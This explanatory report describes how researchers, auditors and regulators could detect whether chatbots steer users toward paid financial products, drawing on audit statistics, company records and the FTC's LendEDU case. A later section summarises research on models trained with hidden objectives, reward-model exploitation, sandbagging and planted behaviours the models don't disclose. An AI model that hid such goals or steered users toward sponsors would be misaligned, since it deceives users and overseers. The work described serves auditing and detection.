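An ad's writing style affected detection more than which model wrote it. MiniLM's recall fell from 93.8% to 87.1% when newer models wrote the ads, but to 70.9% when the older models wrote subtle factual ads. This is a problem for finance, where an ad is likely to give factual reasons, such as a high interest rate or no monthly fee. The random forest, which is light enough for a phone, missed more than half of the subtle factual ads.

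Even in its worst test, the best classifier missed only 22 of 1,904 ads, so software can find advertising in a chatbot's writing. If companies inserted ads into finished answers, as the researchers did, a classifier like this could probably catch most of them.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than these scores suggest. Nearly a third of the test answers contained an ad. Suppose only 1 in 100 real answers does, or 100 in 10,000. From its test results, the best classifier would find nearly all 100 ads and raise about 23 false alarms, so almost one in five of its alarms would be wrong. The random forest would find 91 ads and raise about 530 false alarms. An ad blocker also has to remove the right words, and the best classifier was much less accurate at marking where the product name, the advertiser's name and the rest of the ad began and ended.

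A general chatbot may not be a good substitute for a specialised classifier. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models on a related task, predicting which of two ad positions a reader would prefer. Even the steadiest model gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

The most important limitation of Heineking and colleagues' tests is that a model added the ads to finished answers, which may leave a small break in the flow even when the writing is good. A chatbot with a sponsor in its system prompt would write the whole answer around that sponsor. Heineking and colleagues didn't test this, and they name it as future work.

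### An honest-sounding answer about one bank

Readers and classifiers cannot tell from the text alone whether a bank paid for a recommendation if the chatbot might have written the same sentence without payment. For example, a chatbot asked for a good savings account might accurately reply, "Bank A pays 4%, has no monthly fee and lets you withdraw at any time," whether or not Bank A had paid.

A classifier trained to flag any sentence that recommends a bank would also flag every honest recommendation. Deol and colleagues distinguish between product recommendations that the user asked for and unrequested ones. A classifier using this distinction could catch a chatbot that brings up a credit card while helping with a cover letter. It wouldn't help when a user asks for the best savings account, because the user has requested a recommendation, whether or not the one they get is paid.

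Even a reader who reasoned perfectly would learn little from one answer about whether a bank had paid to be recommended. Suppose a paid deal would raise the chance that the chatbot names Bank A from 30% to 60%, and that one bank in ten has such a deal. Among 100 banks in Bank A's position, the chatbot would name 6 of the 10 with deals and 27 of the 90 without. An answer that names Bank A therefore raises the probability that it has a deal only from 10% to 18% (6 out of 33). The reader would also need to know the 30% figure, which takes many answers to estimate.

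A longer conversation may contain more clues. A careful reader might become suspicious if the chatbot describes one account warmly and finds fault with all the others, as Salvi and colleagues' chatbots did with books. But an honest adviser would also speak more warmly about the best account. When the answer names only one bank, the reader has no other description to compare it with and can't tell from the text whether the chatbot left out a better account.

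Checking the recommended product can reveal bad advice that isn't apparent from the wording. Greubel and colleagues propose that a financial firm shouldn't recommend a product if another available one offers the same benefits and always leaves the customer with more money, unless the firm records a reason specific to that customer. In their experiment, software could apply this rule using the fee formula and the amount invested. Real products are seldom so easy to compare, and the rule detects poor recommendations rather than payments. It would flag a chatbot that picked the worse fund by mistake, but miss a payment from a bank whose account was already the best.

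## Outside audits that can separate the explanations

An auditor can learn little from one answer about whether a bank paid to be in it, but can collect thousands of answers and change one condition at a time. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of a real deal between a bank and a chatbot company, although researchers have tried most of the methods on other products and some on human financial advisers.

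### Deciding what counts as a good answer

The auditor first needs a standard for judging which product is better, preferably written down before the chatbot gives any answers. For savings accounts, it could be the interest a particular customer earns in a year, minus fees. Suppose Account A pays 4% and charges $5 a month, while Account B pays 3.8% and charges nothing. Someone with $5,000 earns $140 from A and $190 from B, but someone with $50,000 earns $1,940 from A and $1,900 from B. The auditor's question to the chatbot therefore has to state the balance. It should also mention anything else that could justify a different choice, such as needing a branch.

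Studies of human advisers work in a similar way. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors to advisers, posing as clients with different investments. The advisers often pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. The researchers had chosen the portfolios, so they knew which clients had little reason to switch.

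*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports a test of life insurance agents in India, who overwhelmingly recommended dominated products that paid them high commissions. This kind of test is much cheaper with chatbots, because a researcher can submit the same imaginary customer's questions a thousand times.

### Writing the questions

Auditors who write all their own questions may unintentionally choose wordings that favour one bank. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* avoided this by taking its questions from public collections of real chats and keeping the original spelling. Half of the questions had eight words or fewer. Monaco and colleagues started from Google search terms, which they drew at random from both common and rare searches. They allowed at most two terms per narrow topic so that car insurance, for example, couldn't dominate the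 insurance questions.

The public chats come disproportionately from people interested in technology, and search terms don't include the personal details that people give a chatbot. An audit of banks could use both and add questions for different types of customer, as Rienecker and colleagues did.

Auditors should also check that their questions don't name any of the banks they are counting. Żatuchin originally described his 250 questions as brand-free, but 55 of them named at least one brand in his sample.

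### Fixing the country, the date and the account

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* sent its questions through home internet connections in the Netherlands and set the browser's language and time zone to match. Every question to ChatGPT and Gemini came from a fresh, logged-out browser, so earlier chats couldn't affect the answer.

Savings rates and search results can change within a day, so an audit that compares two conditions should test both at nearly the same time. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, held back each question until every chatbot session was ready, then sent it to all of them within seconds. The typical gap between asking a chatbot's website and asking its API was 0.17 seconds.

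The auditor then has to repeat each question. When *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. ChatGPT's answers had included an average of 2.65 different websites per question after one request and 5.56 after three. Three repeats are enough to show that answers vary, but far too few to tell whether a chatbot names a bank in 30% or 36% of its answers to a particular question.

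### Counting banks and saving the evidence

Next, the auditor merges different names for the same bank. Backbase combined about 45 groups of names and still undercounted Chase in the bank's own audit. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products, so ChatGPT's answers were somewhat more consistent than the 18% suggests. The auditor also has to decide whether to combine brands with the same owner, such as Unloan and Commonwealth Bank, since a deal with the owner could help either brand.

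A language model can extract the names, but it makes mistakes. Rienecker and colleagues had GPT-4o read every answer five times and took a majority vote. Monaco and colleagues checked 30 answers by hand and found that 96% of the names their model had extracted were correct. Errors are most harmful when they affect one chatbot more than another, for example because it uses a bank's nickname more often.

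An audit should treat empty answers as missing data. In February, 136 of the answers Żatuchin collected were empty, all from GPT-5.2. If he had counted them as answers that named no brand, GPT-5.2's mention rates would have been about 11% lower.

The auditor should save the full text of the answer, a screenshot, the cited links and a copy of each cited page, because a comparison site may change its ranking the next day. Where possible, the record should include pages that the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, ChatGPT's API returned 37 pages per answer on average and cited about three. The auditor should also save any ads. A screenshot of the finished answer may miss some of them, because OpenAI has tested ads that appear while ChatGPT is still working on its reply (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). A screen recording would capture these.

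### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists nine tests and the results to expect if only one explanation were true. In the first three tests, the auditor gives the chatbot the details of several accounts and turns web search off.

| Test | The product is better | The model learned to favour the brand from its training text | The retrieved pages favour the brand | The chatbot company has a deal with the brand |
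|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap only the brand names | The better account still wins | The choice tends to follow the famous name | No effect | The choice tends to follow the partner's name |
| Hide the names | The better account still wins | The preference disappears | No effect | The preference disappears |
| Use invented names | The better account still wins | All famous banks lose their advantage | No effect | The partner loses more than equally famous banks |
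| Include a dominated product | The chatbot avoids it | It may win if its brand is famous | It may win if the pages praise it | It may win if the partner sells it |
| Turn web search off | Little change, if the model knows the current rates | The preference remains | The preference shrinks | Depends on how the deal affects the answer |
| Compare the app with the API | Similar results | Similar results, if the model is the same | Results may differ, because the two find different pages | The partner does better in the app, if the deal covers only the app |
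| Compare plans with and without ads | Similar results | Similar results, if the model is the same | Similar results, if the search is the same | Advertisers do better on the plan with ads |
| Compare companies with different partners | All favour the same bank | Most favour the same famous banks | Similar results where they use the same pages | Each favours its own partner |
| Measure before and after a deal | No change unless the account changes | No change until the model changes | Any chatbot that reads the new pages may change | Only the partner's chatbot changes, when the deal starts |

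Outsiders usually manipulate chatbots through web pages, so the results would be much the same as those in the fourth column. If a developer deliberately trained its model to prefer a bank, the results would resemble those in the third column, except that rival companies' models wouldn't show the same preference.

The name tests can show that merit doesn't explain a chatbot's choice, but they can't easily distinguish fame from payment, because either could make a chatbot favour a name. The last four tests are more useful for detecting payment because they compare places or times where a deal applies with others where it doesn't.

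### Changing the name on the same account

Chu and Hou tested one real brand against nine invented ones. Their test shows the advantage of a known name, but a famous bank would have this advantage with or without a deal. Monaco and colleagues' test with real product pages is more useful here because it also compares real brands with one another.

A page dropped 0.44 places when both its brand and product names were invented, with 0.30 due to the brand name and 0.14 to the product name. Even a less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one. But when the same invented product carried a real brand, it ranked about the same whether that brand was more or less popular. An auditor looking for paid steering should therefore compare the partner bank with other real banks. If the partner's name moves an account up by 0.3 places, and the names of ten similar banks without deals do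 the same, there is no sign that the deal matters.

Models can sometimes identify a brand even when its name is hidden. When Monaco and colleagues removed every name from a page and asked models to guess the brand, they were right 38% of the time. An unusual bonus or set of conditions could identify a bank in the same way. However, models may not make such guesses in an ordinary ranking, and the name effect was the same size whether or not the models could recognise the page.

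The order of the products matters too. Order explained 6.5% of the variation in the rankings in Chu and Hou's study when quality also varied, compared with 1.2% for the brand name. Monaco and colleagues controlled for order by showing each page equally often in every position.

Name tests would be most useful inside the consumer app, where any hidden instruction about a partner would apply. An auditor could paste the same table of accounts into the app and the API, then swap the banks' names. If the partner's name helped an account more in the app than in the API, and other banks' names didn't, that would be suspicious.

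### Offering a worse account

Current models should rarely recommend a dominated fund by mistake, since GPT-5 mini almost never did when Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally. If nearly all of a chatbot's few bad recommendations favoured one fund company, the auditor should look more closely, whereas random error would be a good explanation for bad recommendations spread across many companies.

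This test can miss mild steering. A chatbot might refuse to recommend the partner's fund when it is clearly worse but choose it whenever the two funds are almost equal. The auditor should therefore also test identical bank accounts, swapping the partner's name with those of equally well-known banks.

### Apps, APIs and web search

An app and its API often give different answers for reasons unrelated to money. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) mentions system instructions and memories of earlier chats as possible reasons. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of the sources they displayed for the same question, and 61% of the answer pairs had no sources in common.

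Wang and colleagues compared seven chatbot versions with their closest API equivalents on nine sets of test questions. The APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to the API didn't close the gap. An auditor who finds that a partner bank appears more often in the app than through the API therefore needs to check whether other banks do too.

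Wang and colleagues couldn't turn off web search in Gemini and had to ask the chatbot not to search. Without search, the model may lack current information about which bank pays the most, so a good account can disappear from the answers along with any influence from comparison sites.

Some APIs also provide records of the model's searches, which can help show where a brand name came from. GPT-5.5 writes its first search query before it receives any web page, so if that query names a bank, the model can't have got the name from the retrieved pages. The name could still have come from training or a hidden instruction. In Monaco and colleagues' insurance questions, 8% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 went on to mention were already in its first query, compared with 1% of the least popular.

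### Five extra points after a deal

A before-and-after test can show whether recommendations change when the incentive changes. Anagol and colleagues found that when India began requiring insurance agents to disclose their commission on one type of product, the agents switched to recommending other products that paid high commissions and had no such requirement.

For a chatbot, suppose that Bank A signs a deal with one company. This example is invented. The auditor measures how often that company's chatbot names the bank, and does the same for a rival chatbot with no deal:

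| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with the deal | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Comparison chatbot | 30% | 31% | +1 point |

The second row estimates what would have happened without the deal. Bank A may have raised its savings rate, for instance, which could lead any chatbot to name it more often. Subtracting 1 from 6 leaves 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

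Chance could still explain those 5 points. If each of the four percentages comes from *n* independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.69)/*n*] = √(0.8643/*n*)

With each percentage based on 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.8 to 10.8 points. The result is inconclusive because the deal may have had no effect or an effect twice as large as the estimate.

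With 2,000 answers behind each percentage, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1, which excludes zero. But if the true effect were 5 points, the interval from an audit of that size would exclude zero only about two times in three. An auditor would need about 2,700 answers behind each percentage to raise that to four times in five.

### Why more repeats may not help

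These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question are not. A chatbot that names Bank A once for students will probably name it again when asked the same thing, as Żatuchin found with fintech brands. Asking one question 1,000 times would therefore reveal very little about how the chatbot answers other questions.

Using the same questions before and after the deal removes part of the problem, because each question is then compared with itself. But the deal may affect some questions more than others. Suppose the auditor asks *q* questions, repeats each one *m* times in each period with each chatbot, and the true effect of the deal varies between questions with a standard deviation of *s*. The standard error is then roughly

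√[(0.8643/*m* + *s*²)/*q*]

If *s* is 20 percentage points, the same number of answers can be worth very different amounts:

| Questions | Repeats of each | Answers behind each percentage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.3 points |

Adding questions usually helps more than repeating the same ones. For example, 2,000 answers are just enough to detect the 5-point difference if they come from 400 questions, but not if they come from 50.

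An auditor won't know *s* in advance but can estimate the uncertainty from the results. Monaco and colleagues randomly resampled their questions 1,000 times, keeping all the answers to each question together, and measured how much the result varied. Collecting the answers over several weeks also helps, because answers from one afternoon may all rely on the same search results.

### What else changed that month

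Collecting more answers can't rule out another event that affected only the chatbot with the deal. The auditor can estimate how common such events are by repeating the calculation for 19 similar banks that didn't sign a deal. If several of them also moved by 5 points, Bank A's rise isn't unusual. If Bank A has the largest rise of the 20, the chance of that by luck is 1 in 20.

Large movements do happen without any known deal, such as USAA's fall in EMARKETER's count of insurance answers.

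A model update is one likely reason for a sudden change, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies don't announce many of their updates. Recommendations seem quite stable when the model doesn't change, since brand shares in Żatuchin's two rounds correlated at 0.994. But he used APIs without ads, so his results can't show whether introducing financial ads in ChatGPT changed its recommendations.

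People using the consumer app often can't keep an old version of the model, and the logged-out ChatGPT website doesn't show which model is answering. An auditor could ask the questions every day and see whether a change in the answers came with the deal or with a new model. Comparing two countries would be even better when the deal covers only one of them, since a model update would probably reach both. OpenAI's gradual introduction of ads in different countries allows such comparisons, but its restrictions on financial ads outside the United States make them less useful for studying banks.

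The start date of financial advertising can also be unclear. OpenAI changed its rules on ads in ChatGPT four times between March and August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. An auditor who picked the wrong change as the start could count affected answers as coming from before the ads began.

Publicity is harder to account for. News stories about a partnership put the bank's name on many web pages, which could lead chatbots to mention it even if the contract has no effect on their answers. If a comparison chatbot draws on the same stories, its answers would also change, and the subtraction would remove that effect. But *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of their displayed sources for the same question, so the comparison chatbot may not use the same stories.

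A gap between the announcement and the launch would help the auditor tell the explanations apart. Publicity should start to affect answers after the announcement, but an instruction to promote the partner would more likely take effect at launch. The auditor could also search the saved pages for news about the deal and check whether the rise remains in answers that used none of that news.

### Comparing free and paid plans

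ChatGPT's more expensive plans have no ads, so comparing their answers with the free plan's seems like an obvious test. If OpenAI is right that ads don't influence answers, ChatGPT should favour advertisers no more on the free plan than on the ad-free ones.

The free and paid plans may use different models, which would weaken the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested only one plan per company, so their study doesn't show how much this matters. The auditor can partly correct for it by including banks that don't advertise. Suppose the free plan names advertisers in 24% of answers and the paid plan names them in 20%. If the figures for similar banks that don't advertise are 23% and 19%, both groups have the same 4-point gap, which probably comes from the difference in models. Comparing free accounts with ads on and off would be better, if both settings use the same model.

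An ad could have a large effect on a chatbot's answers if its text reached the model. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a controlled test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled ad raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. With 250 independent answers with the ad and 250 without it, a difference that size would be nearly three times its standard error. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's model can't see the ads by default, so the medical result doesn't predict what happens in ChatGPT. But if that separation failed and the effect were as large, an audit of moderate size could detect it.

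### Advertisers that also get more press

Banks that advertise heavily also tend to be well known, so a chatbot may name them often for reasons unrelated to their ads. Comparing each advertiser with a bank that has similar search traffic and press coverage would only partly correct for this, because no match is perfect. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their sponsors at random, which an outsider can't do with real contracts.

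A cooperating bank could do something similar with its own ads. It could toss a coin each week for half a year to decide whether to advertise in ChatGPT, while an auditor asked the chatbot the same questions every week. The coin toss wouldn't affect press coverage of the bank, so comparing the weeks with and without ads would separate the effect of the ads from that of fame. The bank would need OpenAI's approval to advertise, but neither it nor the auditor would need access to OpenAI's records. The test would miss a delayed effect that carried over into the weeks without ads, and it wouldn't cover a permanent partnership.

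### Accounts with an identical twin

Researchers who audited Google Search measured personalisation by comparing each test account with an identical control account. One such study, cited in *Ads for Agents*, found personalisation in 11.7% of Google results.

The same method would work for a chatbot. Suppose two identical accounts receive different bank recommendations 15% of the time, just by chance. A third account, identical except that it has ad personalisation turned on, differs from the first 22% of the time. Only about 7 points of that 22% can be put down to the setting. Without the twin, an auditor might blame personalisation for all of it. (These figures are invented.)

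Using fresh accounts keeps personalisation out of an audit, but the audit could then miss steering aimed at particular customers. For example, a company might promote a partner's credit card only to people whose earlier chats suggest a high income. To test for this, the auditor can give simulated accounts different histories. Researchers call this a "sock puppet audit", according to Communicate Online. Friedler and colleagues used the method to study ads in ChatGPT, and could have used similar accounts to compare the recommendations above the ads.

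### Strong evidence, or just a reason to ask

The strongest evidence from outside would be a change that follows the deal closely and has no other good explanation:

- The bank's mention rate rises when the deal starts and falls when it ends.
- The rise appears only in the company's own chatbot, and only in the countries and plans that the deal covers.
- Similar banks without a deal don't rise.
- The chatbot starts to recommend the partner even when the question includes a clearly better account.

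The same pattern in several deals would be even more convincing. If the partner had the largest rise among 20 banks in each of three unrelated deals, the probability of that by luck would be 1 in 8,000.

These results would be strong evidence of paid steering, but they wouldn't show that anyone told the chatbot to favour the bank. A commercial deal could change the recommendations without such an instruction. For example, a partnership might give the chatbot a live feed of the bank's interest rates, and the chatbot might then name the bank more often because it has better information about that bank.

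Other results would justify only asking the chatbot company what changed and whether it has a deal with the bank, because each could easily have an innocent cause. These results include a high share of mentions, a gap between free and paid plans, a single rise of 5 points, and a link between advertising and recommendations.

The same goes for a surprising result that the auditor wasn't looking for. Checking 20 banks on five chatbots means 100 comparisons, and about five would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance, even if nobody had paid. Wang and colleagues made 63 comparisons and adjusted their results to account for this. An auditor can also treat the surprising result as a lead and test the same bank again with new questions.

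An audit that finds no difference could still have missed a small effect. An 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 percentage point would require about 68,000 independent answers for each percentage being compared. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the chatbots or triggering their defences against automated use. At that rate, collecting enough answers for one chatbot in one period would take about eight weeks, and the company might well have updated the model by then.

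## What company records and access to the model can prove

An outside audit can link a rise in Bank A's mentions to a partnership, but it can't easily show whether the operator told the chatbot to promote the bank or only gave it better data about the bank's rates. Someone who could read the system prompt might find out quickly.

Other pairs of explanations are just as hard to separate from outside, and each needs a different record:

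| Two explanations that fit the same answers | Record that could separate them | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays for recommendations, or the deal covers something else | Contracts, invoices and payment data | A fee that depends on mentions, clicks or new accounts |
| The chatbot has an instruction to promote the bank, or just better data about it | System prompts and their change history | A line about the bank and the date it first appeared |
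| The search company ranked the bank's page first, or the operator moved it up | Retrieval and ranking logs | The order of the pages before and after the operator's own ranking |
| Raters happened to like answers naming the bank, or the developer rewarded its name | Post-training data and rewards | A reward that rises with the bank's name or its commission |
| The preference came from web text, or from later training | Saved versions of the model's weights | The training stage at which the preference appears |

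None of these records proves paid steering on its own. A contract can show that a bank paid, but the chatbot might have recommended the bank just as often without the money. A system prompt can show that the operator promoted a bank, but perhaps only because an employee thought its account was good. An investigator has to connect the payment to a change in the system and then show that the change altered the recommendations.

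Investigators need past versions of the system prompt as well as the current one, because an operator can delete a sentence from it in seconds. If the operator was testing different prompts on different users, investigators also need logs of which prompt each user got.

### Running the same question twice

An investigator with the records and the model can take questions from the logs and give them to the same version of the model, first with the line about Bank A in the system prompt and then without it. If the chatbot names Bank A 36% of the time with the line and 31% without it, the line adds 5 percentage points. Because only the line has changed, the investigator needs no comparison chatbot and can rule out news coverage of the deal as the cause.

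Access to the model can also reduce the number of answers needed. An outsider would have to collect tens of thousands of answers to detect a change of 1 percentage point. An insider can stop the model just before it names a bank and read the probability it gives to each name. That figure has no sampling error, but it applies only to one question and one opening, such as "The best savings account is from", and real answers begin in many ways. The investigator would still need a wide range of questions, along with saved copies of any web pages the chatbot retrieved.

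Wu and Bao argue that companies should keep such records routinely, because a chatbot's answers vary so much that a regulator may not be able to reproduce a violation. In their design, the chatbot fetches ordinary and sponsored information separately. The system then records which sources contributed to each token of the answer. If a sentence praising Bank A came mainly from text that Bank A supplied, the record would show it.

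They also propose a limit on how much ads may damage an answer. If *U* measures how useful an answer is, the company must ensure that

*U*(answer with ads) ≥ α × *U*(answer without ads)

where α is a number up to 1. With α at 0.8, ads could remove a fifth of the answer's usefulness, which is a lot for someone choosing a pension. The more valuable part for an investigator is that the company would have to produce answers without ads in order to check the rule. It would then have direct evidence of what the chatbot would have recommended without the sponsor.

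This proposal covers information that the chatbot fetches while answering. It would not reveal a preference already in the model's weights, and how much each source contributed to a word can only be estimated.

### How the FTC built its case against LendEDU

The LendEDU case shows how much internal records can add. LendEDU compared student loans and other financial products and described its rankings as "objective" and "unbiased". According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), LendEDU based its rankings, star ratings and positions in rate tables on payment, and added and removed companies for the same reason.

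*FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case Related to Deceptive Rankings and Fake Reviews* quotes at length from the complaint, which relied on LendEDU's emails and contracts. After one student loan refinancing company slipped from first place to third, LendEDU's chief executive asked it for $9.50 a click to return to the top, and it agreed to pay $8.50. LendEDU later asked for $16 to keep it there and got $15. Another lender agreed to pay $16 a click and moved from fourth place to third, under a contract that promised "[n]o lower than position 3". A lender that refused to pay more for second place dropped to fifth or lower.

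Someone watching only the website would have seen lenders move up and down, which also happens on honest sites when rates change, but the emails linked these moves to prices.

Internal records also helped expose fake reviews. LendEDU had 126 reviews on the review site Trustpilot, and the FTC alleged that employees, relatives, friends and other associates had written or made up 111 of them. People had to enter an email address to use LendEDU's loan comparison tool, but only 11 of the reviewers' addresses matched any that consumers had given the company.

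After learning of the investigation, LendEDU added a notice suggesting that payments may affect its ratings. The FTC considered this insufficient, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews*. Many comparison sites carry similar notices, but "may" is too vague when a site charges $15 a click for first place.

LendEDU settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC announced that the final order required the company to pay $350,000 and barred it from misrepresenting how payment affects its content. The proposed terms also required LendEDU to disclose that effect, keep certain records and send the FTC further compliance reports within 10 business days of a written request.

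A similar case against a chatbot company could start from its public promises. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that were false, it could be deceptive in the same way as LendEDU's claim to be unbiased, but there is no evidence that it is false.

The documents might be less clear, though. A chatbot has no fixed ranking, so a contract might promise a bank a certain share of mentions instead of a particular place. If the company rewarded the model for commissions during training, there might be no email about any particular bank. The investigator would then need the training records and the model itself.

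### Tracing an answer to its training text

The simplest way to trace an answer is to search the training text for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open model OLMo. Within seconds, it finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them.

If OLMo wrote an unusual sentence praising a bank, and the same sentence appeared in a press release in its training data, the match would be a good lead. But it wouldn't prove that the press release caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from many other pages. A short phrase such as "no monthly fee" will match a huge number of documents that had nothing to do with the answer. The search also misses paraphrases, and for most commercial chatbots, only the developer could run it.

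Influence functions try to estimate the effect of a document instead of looking for matching words. Let *f* be the logarithm of the probability that the model names Bank A. If the developer had given a training document *z* slightly more weight, the change in *f* per unit of extra weight would be approximately

−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the penalty on the document changes as the model's weights change, and ∇*f* describes how the chance of naming Bank A changes. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the average penalty over all the training text. A document has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the model more likely to name Bank A.

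In a toy model with one weight, suppose ∇*f* is 2, *H* is 4 and ∇*L*(*z*) is −3. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3), or 1.5. If the training text contains 1,000 equally weighted documents, removing this one changes *f* by about −1.5/1,000. Removing 100 similar documents would change *f* by about −0.15 and lower the probability of Bank A from 40% to about 34%. The formula is only reliable for small changes, so the 34% is a rough estimate.

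Real models have billions of weights, which makes *H* far too large to calculate exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used approximations to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a document's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the question and answer. This may help explain why chatbots can describe banks they rarely suggest.

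The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to retrain the model without the documents and see whether it still favours the bank. This is practical for a small model but very expensive for a large commercial one. An influential article may not have been paid for, so the investigator would also need invoices from the bank's public relations agency or the website to show that the bank paid for the text.

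### When the training data never mention the bank

Searching post-training data for a bank's name can fail to explain a model's preference, even if the developer hands over everything. Parikh searched OLMo's training pairs and found almost no examples that could explain the brands the model picked. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with a preference could pass it to another model built on the same base, through training data that seemed unrelated to the preference.

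The researchers told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. After training, the second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the data contained no mention of owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

Nobody has shown this with banks in a commercial chatbot. But developers often train models on text written by other models from the same family, so besides searching the training data for "Bank A", an investigator should ask which model wrote the data and whether that model had a commercial instruction at the time.

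### Comparing saved versions

A developer that keeps copies of a model from different stages of training can find out when a preference appeared, as Parikh did with open models. Suppose the model names Bank A 20% of the time after pretraining, 21% after learning from example answers and 45% after training with rewards. The investigator can then check what the last stage rewarded and repeat it without the suspicious reward. If the new copy names Bank A about 22% of the time, that reward explains most of the rise.

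Someone with access to two versions of a model can also compare the numbers inside them while they process the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after extra training on one narrow subject, using the first few words of unrelated text. The differences often revealed the subject. When the researchers added these differences back into a model as it wrote, it produced text resembling the extra training data.

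This method could help an investigator who has two versions of a chatbot but no record of how the developer trained the newer one. If the differences pointed towards a particular credit card, that would be a strong lead. But the method works best when the extra training covers little else. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary training text made the traces much weaker, and a commercial developer usually changes many things at once.

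### Looking for a planted preference

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a test of whether investigators can find a goal deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted the systems that score its answers would reward, even when this made the answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

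Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that inside access helps.

AI agents later tried the same puzzle in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. These agents are much weaker than current models, so an automated search would probably succeed more often now.

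Other exercises give less reason for confidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably tell them from normal models, even though some of its methods examined the models' internal workings. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, which the models don't disclose when asked. The AI agents investigating them did best with tools that generate varied questions for the model, rather than tools that look inside it.

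None of these exercises planted a preference for a bank. Such a preference would be easier to find in one way, because investigators would already know to test financial recommendations and could try every large bank in turn, while the teams in the Anthropic exercise had no such hint. But if a payment raised a bank's mentions from 30% to 36%, the change would be much harder to spot than chocolate in a recipe. Failing to find a preference is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, unless the same investigators can reliably find preferences of that size in test models.

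A search of the weights also can't show why a model has a preference. A model could learn to favour Bank A from newspapers or from a paid training set, and in either case its weights may make the name more likely. Only the training records and the contract can show whether money was involved.

### Who can demand the records

Customers and academic researchers usually have no right to see a chatbot company's contracts, prompts or weights. Regulators can get them, but most of their powers to do so apply only if they suspect a violation or the company falls within their remit.

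In the United States, the FTC can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. It can also order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, asking in part how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC could send similar orders about financial recommendations.

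State attorneys general can also bring cases, including under the federal law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator. Someone who sues a company can ask a court to order it to hand over relevant documents, but they first need a plausible case, which an outside audit could help provide.

A deal also leaves records at the bank. Regulators already supervise banks, so they may find it easier to get the contract and payment records from a bank than from an AI company. The bank's files could show that it paid for each new customer the chatbot sent, but they are unlikely to contain the system prompt or the reward that the developer used in training.

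### A warning about steering, withdrawn after 14 months

In February 2024, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* explained how comparison tools for financial products could break federal law by favouring products that earn the operator more money. It expressly included chatbots that work as comparison tools.

Its argument relied on the ban on "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on a company to act in their interests. A tool can encourage that reliance by claiming to be objective or by promising to match people with the "right" product. Evidence that users don't realise payments affect the recommendations also counts, and most people in the experiments with persuasive chatbots didn't realise this.

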